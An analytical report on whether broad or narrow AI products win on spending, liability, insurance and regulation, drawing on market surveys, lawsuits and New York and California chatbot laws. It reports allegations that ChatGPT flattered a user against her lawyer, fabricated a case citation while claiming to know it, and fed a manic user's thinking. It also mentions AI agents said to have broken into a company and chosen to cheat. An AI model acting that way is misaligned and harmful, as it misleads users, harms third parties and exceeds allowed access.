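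A broad product is usually at a disadvantage when the airline decides what data to share. The refund assistant needs bookings, fare rules and payment records. The general assistant becomes more useful with every collection of documents it can search, but each collection has an owner who may refuse access. One wrong setting could also show salary records to the whole staff. The airline can avoid these problems by giving the assistant no access to company data. Employees can still use it to draft letters, but it can't tell them anything about the airline's business.

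The next step is a pilot, a limited trial with real users. Of the companies, 83% turned fewer than half of their pilots into full deployments. Among managers, 65% ranked strong adoption by users among their reasons for expanding a pilot, and 49% ranked a clear financial return. A general assistant can gain users in every department, but its return is harder to show. The airline can count completed refunds but not the minutes that hundreds of people save on unrelated jobs. In Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026), 94% of 100 senior technology leaders said that their organisations had no consistent company-wide way to judge the return on AI.

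The contract sets the price, the permitted uses, each side's rights over the data and sometimes the insurance that the seller must carry. Harvey's platform agreement, for example, covers both use and data. A third of the managers would most like to pay by result, but only 13% said they mostly encountered such pricing, while 45% mostly encountered usage charges. A narrow product can offer payment by result more easily than a general one.

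Large companies buy from several suppliers, although a general product could in principle replace most of the airline's separate purchases. The average company paid about three of the seven suppliers that Fu and colleagues list. Still, 93% of companies named Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as their main AI supplier, and all four sell general assistants. Fu and colleagues work for Madrona, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups, and they wrote the report as advice to founders. The finding that products usually work but founders neglect integration suits that purpose, although the managers had no obvious reason to avoid criticizing the products.

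### Menlo's estimates for 2025

Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, estimates how much companies spend on each kind of AI product. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, the firm's third annual report on the subject, put spending on AI applications at about $19 billion. They divided it into three categories:

- Horizontal products, for employees in any job, took $8.4 billion. Most of this went to assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot.
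- Departmental products, for particular roles such as software development or sales, took $7.3 billion, including $4.0 billion for coding tools.
- Vertical products, for particular industries, took $3.5 billion. Healthcare accounted for $1.5 billion of this and law for $650 million.

The estimates combine a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies with a model of sellers' revenue based on public information and industry reporting. Many AI companies are private and don't publish accounts, so the split is an informed guess. The estimates leave out AI features inside existing software, such as the assistant in an accounting program. Many of these features do one job, so the estimates probably understate spending on narrow AI.

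Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which Tully and colleagues mark with an asterisk, but they don't give the size of the stake. Anthropic sells a general assistant, a coding tool and access to the models on which many specialist products run, so Menlo can gain whether buyers prefer broad products or narrow ones. Menlo has also invested in specialist firms, including Eve, which makes software for lawyers. Its stake in Anthropic is therefore a better reason to doubt its figures for Anthropic's market share than to doubt its split between product types.

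### Broad or narrow depends on the classification

In Menlo's figures for 2025, whether narrow or general products took most application spending depends on how one classifies departmental tools. Narrow products took 56% if all departmental tools count as narrow, but general products took 65% if the coding tools among them count as general.

Coding agents are fairly narrow in the people they serve but very broad in the actions they can take, so neither "narrow" nor "general" describes them well. Companies buy them for their programmers, much as they buy Harvey for their lawyers. But a coding agent can also read files, run commands and write a program for almost any office task, and OpenAI's Codex has attracted many users who aren't developers.

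Analysts sometimes miss the distinction. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) describes Menlo's $8.4 billion as "horizontal/coding", although Menlo classed coding as departmental. The paper is mainly about a larger problem, which is that analysts define AI spending differently. Published estimates for 2025 range from Menlo's $37 billion, which includes infrastructure and applications, to $1.478 trillion from the research firm Gartner, which counts smartphones, servers and chips. As a share of the larger totals, spending on either narrow products or general assistants looks negligible.

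How coding is classified matters more because the market has grown. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that the application market reached $77.3 billion, about four times its size the year before, including $34.0 billion for coding and $25.0 billion for chatbots. The chatbot category also includes productivity assistants and seems to cover roughly what Menlo called horizontal products in 2025.

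| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal products or chatbots | $8.4 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Coding tools | $4.0 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Everything else | $6.8 billion | $18.3 billion |
| General share if coding is general | 65% | 76% |
| General share if coding is narrow | 44% | 32% |
| General share without coding | 55% | 58% |

The share of general products rose 11 percentage points in a year if coding counts as general, but fell 12 points if it counts as narrow. Without coding, the split between general and narrow products barely changed. This assumes everything else is narrow, which is probably true of most of it, since the largest items include healthcare and customer service.

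The two years are not perfectly comparable. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports Menlo's finding that coding grew 7.7-fold, which implies a 2025 figure of about $4.4 billion instead of $4.0 billion. Sources also differ on what the new totals measure. The news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026) describes them as annualised, meaning September's rate of spending extended over a full year, while *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (SaaStr, 2026) treats them as what companies will spend in 2026. If they are annualised, actual spending for the year will probably be lower, and coding, the fastest-growing category, will have a smaller share of it.

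Some narrow products grew faster than general chatbots, and others grew more slowly. According to SaaStr's account of Menlo's figures, spending on customer-service tools rose 4.3-fold to $2.7 billion, compared with threefold for chatbots, but spending on marketing tools rose only 1.8-fold to $1.2 billion. Menlo argues that buyers spend money where agents can take action, learn a routine and check the result. Programmers can test code, and a help desk can check whether a customer received the right refund, but nobody can check an advertising slogan in the same way. On this account, buyers reward work they can verify, and narrow products don't always provide it.

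The categories may soon be harder to separate. Claude Code and Codex, both from companies that also sell general assistants, accounted for $24.0 billion of the coding total in 2026, up from about $1 billion. Once OpenAI merges Codex with ChatGPT, as it plans to, analysts will have to divide each subscription between coding and other uses, perhaps by measuring how each employee uses it.

### What start-ups buy

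Start-ups usually have no purchasing department, so their choices give some idea of what companies buy when there is less paperwork. *The AI Application Spending Report* (Moore, Andrusko and Amble, 2025) ranked the 50 AI application companies that received the most money from the more than 200,000 customers of Mercury, a financial technology company, from June to August 2025. About 60% of the 50 companies sold horizontal products and 40% sold vertical ones.

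The 60% figure is the share of companies on the list that are horizontal, though Moore and colleagues present it as a slight majority of spending. OpenAI, in first place, counts the same as the company in fiftieth. Since OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places, horizontal companies' share of spending could be much higher than 60%.

Their labels also differ from Menlo's. They call a product vertical if it serves a specific role, such as recruiting or customer service, which Menlo would call departmental. They count tools for building apps and for making images, video and audio as horizontal because people in any job can now use them. At one point they count only 17 vertical companies, or 34% of the list. Adding the four app-building companies and the ten creative ones would raise that to 31, or 62%. The horizontal majority therefore depends on how one classifies these 14 companies, whose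 kinds of products were once for engineers and designers.

Moore and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies of many kinds. Their data leave out anything a start-up paid for through another bank or card. The data also cover only three months in 2025, before the boom in coding agents.

### Spending, deployment and use

AI products rank differently by deployment, spending, frequency of use and perceived value. A company can deploy a product widely but spend little on it, and employees can use a product every day without finding it especially valuable.

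General assistants are well ahead in deployment. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, found that 47% worked for organisations that were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for coding agents. Yet Menlo estimates that more is spent on coding than on chatbots.

One reason for the difference is that an agent can keep working, and running up costs, long after a person would have stopped asking questions. Agents now account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models, according to Menlo, which has invested in the service. A few heavy users also account for much of the spending. SaaStr reports that the average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI in 2026, while the median company spent about 1.2 times. Total spending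 therefore reflects a few enthusiastic buyers more than the typical company. The McKinsey survey covers many countries and Menlo's covers only the United States, which may also explain part of the difference.

Specialised tools are also less widespread than chatbots. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers" with everyone else. The high performers attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and described its value as significant.

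| Organisations scaling each tool | High performers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Specialised AI tools | 44% | 24% |
| Coding agents | 40% | 20% |

High performers were 1.8 times as likely as others to be scaling specialised tools and 1.7 times as likely to be scaling chatbots. Organisations that do well with AI seem to use more of both, so their greater use of specialised tools is weak evidence that narrow products pay better. The survey also can't show whether the tools caused the profits or profitable organisations bought more tools.

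Even within one department, the most common use of AI may not be the most valuable. In a survey of 50 managers in technology departments by Fu and colleagues, 74% said their teams used AI to analyse and clean data, but only 12% named this as the most valuable use. Slightly fewer, 68%, said their teams used it to write code, but 40% named that as the most valuable. A company that budgeted by value would therefore favour coding over data analysis.

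Some narrow software does not appear in the spending figures. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the function itself with coding agents. If an airline builds its own crew-scheduling tool this way, an analyst may record its payment for the coding agent as spending on a general product, even though the airline ends up with a program that does one job. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI solutions instead of building them, up from 53% in 2024. The two surveys cover different things, since many of the products that companies now build themselves may contain no AI.

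### What consumers choose

Consumers have no security department and rarely need anyone's permission, so most of the obstacles to adopting a broad product don't apply to them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Few products have that many, and OpenAI's best-known product, ChatGPT, can be used for almost any subject.

People use ChatGPT for much more than work. Tully and colleagues cite an estimate from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and others, that roughly 27% of use is work-related. The same assistant therefore serves people at the office and at home, which is consistent with the argument from varied needs. A specialist product for one profession would miss most of this demand.

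A total for all users doesn't show how widely each person's questions range. If 100 people each used an assistant for one purpose, all of them different, the company would see demand for 100 functions, but each customer could be just as happy with a narrow product. If each person instead used it for 20 purposes, they would lose a great deal by switching to separate products. Telling these cases apart requires data on individual users over time.

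The number of users is also a poor guide to what people will pay for. Many people use ChatGPT for free, so choosing the broader product costs them nothing. Others do pay, and Moore and colleagues report that consumers provided 75% of OpenAI's revenue in October 2024 and that later estimates were closer to half. Consumers also pay for narrower products. Midjourney, which makes images, still earned most of its revenue from consumers in 2025.

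Consumers' habits also influence what companies buy. Twelve of the 50 companies on the start-up spending list also appeared on a ranking of popular consumer products, and 11 of those 12 had started by selling mainly to individuals. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications came from products that spread through individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. Counting tools such as ChatGPT Plus that employees pay for with their own cards could raise the figure to nearly 40%. Narrow products spread this way too. The coding tool Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before its maker hired anyone to sell to large companies. But an employee who already uses a general assistant at home can start using it at work without waiting for the security review and the decision about data through which the company would otherwise have limited what the assistant could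 do.

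## Whether lawsuits and insurance make breadth costly

Customers who choose a broad product don't pay for most of the harm it does to other people. Lawsuits can move that cost to the company that makes it, and insurance can turn the cost into a yearly premium. If legal costs and premiums rise with a product's scope, some companies will probably narrow their products even without a new law.

### Why liability should rise with scope

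A broader product can cause more kinds of harm. A help desk that handles only refunds can misstate a refund rule, but it can't give anyone the wrong drug dose. A broader product is also harder to test, so customers will find some failures before the company's testers do.

For each kind of use, the expected yearly cost of lawsuits is

number of uses × chance that a use leads to a successful claim × cost of a claim.

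Suppose an airline's assistant answers refund questions, and the airline considers letting it answer travellers' questions about medication too. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Refund questions | Medication questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a successful claim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a claim | $800 | $5 million |
| Expected cost a year | $8,000 | $500,000 |

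Medication questions are a tenth as common but cost more than 60 times as much. If the airline earns $1 from each answer, they bring in $100,000, but the airline still loses $400,000 on them. If only one answer in 10 million leads to a successful claim, the cost falls to $50,000 and the airline profits from answering them. Covering more subjects therefore nearly always adds liability, but staying narrow is more profitable only if a new subject costs more in claims than it earns. That depends heavily on how often injured people win in court.

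### A settled case reopened with ChatGPT

In March 2026 the American insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago (Nippon Life 2026). The complaint concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer. Nippon approved her claim in 2019 but stopped her benefits in 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued Nippon, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring the same claim again.

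A year later Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. It drafted a motion arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only later. The judge refused to reopen the case, finding that she had simply had second thoughts.

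Dela Torre had followed that motion with 21 others, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. She also started a second lawsuit against two other companies and later added Nippon as a defendant. By March 2026 she had filed nearly 60 motions, requests and similar papers in that case. Nippon says she used ChatGPT's help for all of them. One filing cited a 2013 decision that does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the decision, the response included a claim of familiarity with the case and a summary of it.

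Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her misuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. That order could matter more than the $10.3 million, which comes to less than a cent for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, because having to stop giving legal help would force the company to narrow ChatGPT throughout the state.

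In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). OpenAI said that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that she was responsible for her own arguments. The company also argues that software that predicts the next word can't have the knowledge and intent that two of the claims require (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

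Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. Nippon alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors its users' chats. Kalish reports that Nippon also cited OpenAI's account of a swarm of AI agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as knowing certain facts and deciding to cheat. The motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026.

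### Why the claim reaches a product never sold as a lawyer

Nippon reads Illinois law to mean that anyone who does certain work, such as preparing court papers or advising people about their cases, is practising law. ChatGPT does this work for anyone who asks, so on that reading OpenAI could be practising law without having launched a legal product. Medicine and other professions also require licences, so a general assistant could run into several sets of licensing rules at once, including some its maker never thought about.

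Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, argues that a person who had done what ChatGPT did would probably have broken the rule, because ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own situation and helped draft her filings instead of giving general information. Kalish agrees that a case against an unlicensed friend would be easy to win. But Nippon relied on a statute from the mid-1800s about unlicensed persons. Kalish thinks the obvious choice was a 1917 Illinois act that forbids corporations to provide legal services. OpenAI might therefore win because ChatGPT isn't a person, but another plaintiff could still succeed under the 1917 act.

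In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, proposes a different basis for the case. In product liability law, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. Kahana's alternative is an assistant that refuses to draw conclusions about the user's own legal case, whatever the user says. This is a scope restriction, so a court that accepted the argument would be treating the lack of such a restriction as the defect. Kahana acknowledges that no court has yet applied product law to generative AI in this way. He first proposed such a design in 2012, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

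The restriction would also take help away from people without lawyers, who brought half of all new federal appeals in 2025, according to Pierga. Jonah Perlin, a law professor Pierga interviewed, thinks that, on balance, AI gives people access to the courts when they would otherwise have none. A court deciding whether the alternative design was reasonable would have to weigh the loss of that help against the burden on people like Nippon's lawyers.

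Whichever theory Nippon uses, its case depends more on the subject, law, than on how broad the product is. A product that did nothing but draft lawsuits for the public would face the same licensing claim, and its maker couldn't argue that it had only sold a general tool. Harvey covers almost every area of law, but it is less exposed because it restricts its customers to law firms and large companies, where a licensed lawyer can check the work.

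### A narrow chatbot that still made its owner liable

A company can also lose in court over a narrow product that stays on its subject. Air Canada lost such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline didn't give him a refund.

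Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal said the passenger, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

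The chatbot's narrow scope may even have made the claim easier to win. A customer can reasonably expect an airline's own help desk to know its fares. Relying on a general assistant's answer to the same question would be harder to justify, because the customer could easily have checked the airline's rules online.

Narrow scope did limit the damages, which couldn't be much more than the price of the tickets. But if a help desk handled 40,000 queries a day and one in 10,000 led to a claim this size, the airline would still pay about C$1.2 million a year. It could, however, estimate that cost before launch from its fares and test results, and correct the faulty rule once a customer complained.

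The decision doesn't rule out a different result in other cases. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether clear terms would have protected the airline. Air Canada also didn't say what type of chatbot it used, and it may not have been a generative one.

### Suits over health and violence

A refund service could not easily cause most of the harms alleged in other recent suits against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for reducing her anti-seizure drug. They say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until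 he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for encouraging dangerous behaviour. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT fed his manic thinking. A woman in Florida alleges that it encouraged a mass shooting at a university. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

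These cases are good evidence that a single broad product can face claims in unrelated fields, but weaker evidence that breadth is expensive. All are still allegations, and a product with more than a billion users would attract lawsuits even if it covered only one subject. Some of the alleged harms may also depend more on how the product talks to people than on how many subjects it covers. A companion app built only for emotional support could encourage a manic user just as easily.

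### New terms for the same product

A developer that fears such claims can narrow its product or change only its terms of use. Nippon Life says that OpenAI changed its policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* quotes the policy as covering legal and medical advice given "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". If Nippon Life's date is right, the change came nine months after Dela Torre's motion. Kahana dates it to October 2024, which would put it before her first questions about her case.

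A prohibition on users does not stop the assistant from answering. In its complaint, filed four months after the change, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT still provides legal services to any user who requests them, and it includes examples of advice, research and a drafted court paper. In a filing two months later, OpenAI called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice in courts", which suggests that it still helps people with their cases. No one has published a comparison of ChatGPT's answers before and after the change, but the terms probably changed much more than the product did.

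OpenAI's terms of use may help it against lawsuits from its own users. RTÉ reports that the company relies on users' agreement not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. The terms are less useful against Nippon, which was suing over someone else's use of ChatGPT and was not a party to that user's agreement. Kahana adds that a manufacturer can't use a disclaimer to escape product liability for a dangerous design.

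OpenAI's choice is also evidence about incentives. Users value answers to legal and medical questions, and refusing to give them would send some users to a rival. Adding a clause to the terms costs almost nothing. If OpenAI expected to lose many cases like Nippon's, it would have good reason to restrict the product despite the lost business. It apparently hasn't done so, which suggests that it still expects breadth to earn more than it costs, although it may also be waiting for a judge to rule.

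### What the new insurance exclusions remove

Insurers can make breadth costly before any court does, by charging more to cover it or refusing to cover it. Many American insurers use standard policy forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. Businesses buy this insurance against claims that they injured someone, damaged property or caused "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

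| Form | Part of the insurance it changes | Claims it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

None of the three exclusions depends on a product's scope. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", gives their shared definition, which covers any machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses. Both ChatGPT and a refund desk built on a general-purpose model fit this definition. An airline could stay outside it by using a chatbot that only gives answers written by staff, so the exclusions may encourage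 simpler technology more than narrower products.

However, the same exclusion can cost two companies very different amounts. An airline whose assistant answers refund questions loses little when its insurer stops covering bodily injury from generative AI, because a wrong answer rarely injures anybody. A company whose assistant gives advice about medicines loses protection against its largest possible claims. Such exclusions can therefore indirectly reward a company for restricting its product to subjects in which mistakes cost only money.

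They would probably have made no difference to Moffatt or Nippon. Both complained mainly of financial loss, which usually falls under errors and omissions insurance, a separate kind that covers mistakes in a company's services. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy and for directors' liability. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, by the law firm Jones Day, quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That would include a small model that only sorts emails. The exclusion therefore applies even to a narrow AI product unless the company negotiates an exception, and Jones Day advises policyholders to seek one for incidental uses of AI.

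Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the ISO forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in the summer of 2026 that he had no figure. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them, but she pointed out that harsh exclusions could drive customers to competitors. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells insurance to companies that have lost this cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

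The rise in AI-related lawsuits gives insurers a reason to act. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which these suits increased almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, and Carrier Management notes that the data came from Testudo. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, and many of these disputes concern how developers built their models. A developer that trained a model on copyrighted books could face the same claim whether it sold the model inside a general assistant or a narrow refund service.

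### Insurance for a defined use

Specialised AI insurance could reward narrowness more directly, because an insurer can set a price for a defined use. Suppose a product handles a million refunds a year and each mistake costs an average of $300. If an insurer tests 3,000 random refunds and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. It can then expect no more than about 1,000 mistakes a year, costing $300,000, or 30 cents a refund. It could offer a warranty for slightly more than that and lower the price as evidence came in.

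The insurer can't do the same calculation for a general assistant, because it has no complete list of uses to sample from and the harm from a mistake might range from the loss of a few cents to a death. Kahana considers liability for everything an AI might say practically uninsurable. He argues that liability for missing safeguards would be more limited, because it depends on whether the designer included controls that would have prevented a foreseeable kind of harm.

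Testudo's cover does not quite follow this logic. Under the plan that Big "I" described before the launch, Testudo would insure companies that use generative AI from outside suppliers, for example in a customer-service chatbot. It would cover financial loss, bodily injury, property damage, defamation, some infringement claims and leaks of protected information. It would not yet insure firms that customise a general model for a particular application, or developers that sell AI as a service, reasoning that these developers have other insurance. An airline could therefore buy cover for its help desk, but the specialist firm that adapted the model for it could not. Eligibility depended more on a company's place in the supply chain than on how narrow its product was. Testudo also promised to avoid long audits, which makes it less likely to price each use closely.

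Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes another way insurance can favour a defined use. Whether a policy pays usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. A claim that software failed may fall under technology errors and omissions insurance, a claim about biased hiring under employment insurance, and a leak of customer data under cyber insurance. Insurers are now narrowing each of these policies separately. A company that uses AI only for refunds has to check one or two of them for gaps, while a company whose staff use a general assistant to screen applicants, write advertisements and analyse customer data has to check nearly all of them.

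Some insurers now add clauses that cover a list of specified AI risks. Such a list suits a refund service, but people will soon use a general assistant in ways that carry risks not on the list. Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, says this kind of insurance is still at an early stage and not widely adopted.

Even a well-defined product may be hard to insure if it runs on the same general-purpose model as thousands of others. Fenwick lists possible large-scale, systemic harm among insurers' reasons for pulling back. An insurer can usually cover one airline's mistaken refunds with premiums from airlines that made none. But if a model update causes the same mistake at every airline in the same week, all the claims arrive together. An insurer worried about this would have to charge for the risk from the shared model as well as the risk from the airline's use of it, so the airline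 would get a smaller discount for keeping the scope narrow.

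## Laws that favour narrow products, and the case for more of them

A law can favour narrow products by exempting them from duties that broad ones must meet. New York passed such a law, S9051B, in 2026 to protect children who use chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies have 65 days after signing to prepare, down from 180 in two earlier drafts.

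### What New York exempts

The law, printed as the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A few concern content, such as promoting suicide or describing sexually explicit conduct, but most concern how a chatbot behaves towards the user. The chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or bring up personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier.

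A company may offer these features only to people it has verified are adults. People whose age it hasn't checked get the same version as children. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Contract terms that shift the liability to users are void.

The law reaches well beyond products sold as companions. It covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", unless the company offers it solely for one of three purposes:

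- Customer service or information about a business's products, if the chatbot is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".
- Efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, on the same condition.
- A business's internal purposes or its employees' productivity, with no such condition.

Legislators added the inability condition in stages. New York's 2025 law on AI companions exempts systems used only for customer service, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The first draft of the new law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), also based its exemptions only on purpose. The second draft added the condition for customer service, and the final version also applied it to research and technical assistance. Nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read the condition, or whether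 any product built on a general-purpose model can meet it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation applying the law to a particular product.

### A retailer, a general assistant and an employer

A clothing retailer that runs its help desk chatbot on a rented general-purpose model is responsible for the chatbot, because the law applies to whoever provides it to the user. If the chatbot can discuss only clothes, orders and returns, the retailer doesn't have to check anyone's age. Such a chatbot can also tell customers that they look wonderful in a jacket, because the exemption lifts the whole prohibition.

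If the help desk also writes poems on request, it probably fails the condition, and the compliments about jackets become a problem too. Suppose it has 200,000 conversations a year with New Yorkers and flatters one customer in 1,000. If a court counted all 200 of those conversations as violations, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. The law doesn't define how to count violations, and a court could impose much less. But a help desk earns nothing from poems, so the retailer's best choice is to narrow the product, or to use a chatbot that only gives answers written by staff, which isn't generative and so falls outside the law.

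A literal reading of the condition could also discourage a useful safeguard. Anthropic wants Claude to direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever product it is running in. A help desk that gave a suicidal customer the number of a crisis line would be responding outside its purpose. A court would be unlikely to punish that, but a cautious retailer might still ask its lawyers before allowing it.

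The maker of a general assistant can't use the customer-service or research exemption without giving up most of what it sells. It can instead check users' ages or remove the twelve features for everyone it hasn't checked. Neither makes the assistant much narrower, since a chatbot can explain tax law or fix a program without flattering the user. Age checks are a nuisance, however, because ticking a box marked "adult" isn't enough. Companies must also offer at least one method that doesn't depend solely on a government ID, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026).

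Age checks may even give broad products an advantage over moderately narrow ones. If a check costs 50 cents, the maker of one assistant spends 50 cents on someone who uses it for 20 purposes, while the makers of 20 separate products without an exemption would spend a total of $10 on the same person. A tutoring app is at a greater disadvantage because most of its users are children, so checking their ages doesn't help. Its maker must either drop the regulated features or limit the app's conversations to schoolwork.

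An employer can give its staff, including 17-year-olds, the broadest assistant on the market, provided it is for internal use. The law therefore gives companies no reason to narrow the general assistants they buy for employees. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spend billions of dollars a year on these assistants. Local governments may have less freedom, because the law's first two drafts explicitly exempted state and local agencies' internal systems, but the final version mentions only a "business entity".

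### Objections to the definition

Business groups objected mainly to the number of products the law covers. The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, argued in a May 2026 memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that the definition would cover tools for tutoring, coding, shopping and research, none of which cause the harms associated with companions. The group preferred the 2025 law's definition, which covers only systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. The memo addressed the first draft. Legislators dropped two other provisions the group opposed, a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and a right for injured people to sue, but kept the definition's wording.

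Supporters reply that children don't keep to the purpose a product was sold for. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that helped write the bill, argues that users who begin with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend. This is a good reason to cover a homework helper that can also discuss loneliness, but a weaker reason to cover a coding assistant whose users are nearly all adults.

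The list of features has also drawn criticism. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays one of the forum's examples, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The limit on memory may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. Vague rules make the exemptions more valuable, because an exempt company doesn't have to work out what counts as flattery.

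### California's exemptions and a bill on professional advice

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, but exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, internal research or technical assistance. These exemptions depend only on how the bot is used, as in New York's 2025 law. But California exempts a video-game character only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. A studio that wants this exemption must restrict the character's topics.

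Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out that SB 243 also lets injured people sue, unlike New York's 2025 law. In September 2026 California added SB 1119, which requires risk assessments and independent audits to protect children. Brinsa notes that it generally requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, whereas in New York a single bad output might be a violation.

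A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable for any substantive response that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it (PPC Land, 2026). The bill covers law, medicine, psychology, architecture and several other professions. Users could sue for their losses even if they had been told they were talking to a machine. Because liability would depend on what a natural person is allowed to do, the bill would also weaken OpenAI's argument in the Nippon case that ChatGPT is not a person.

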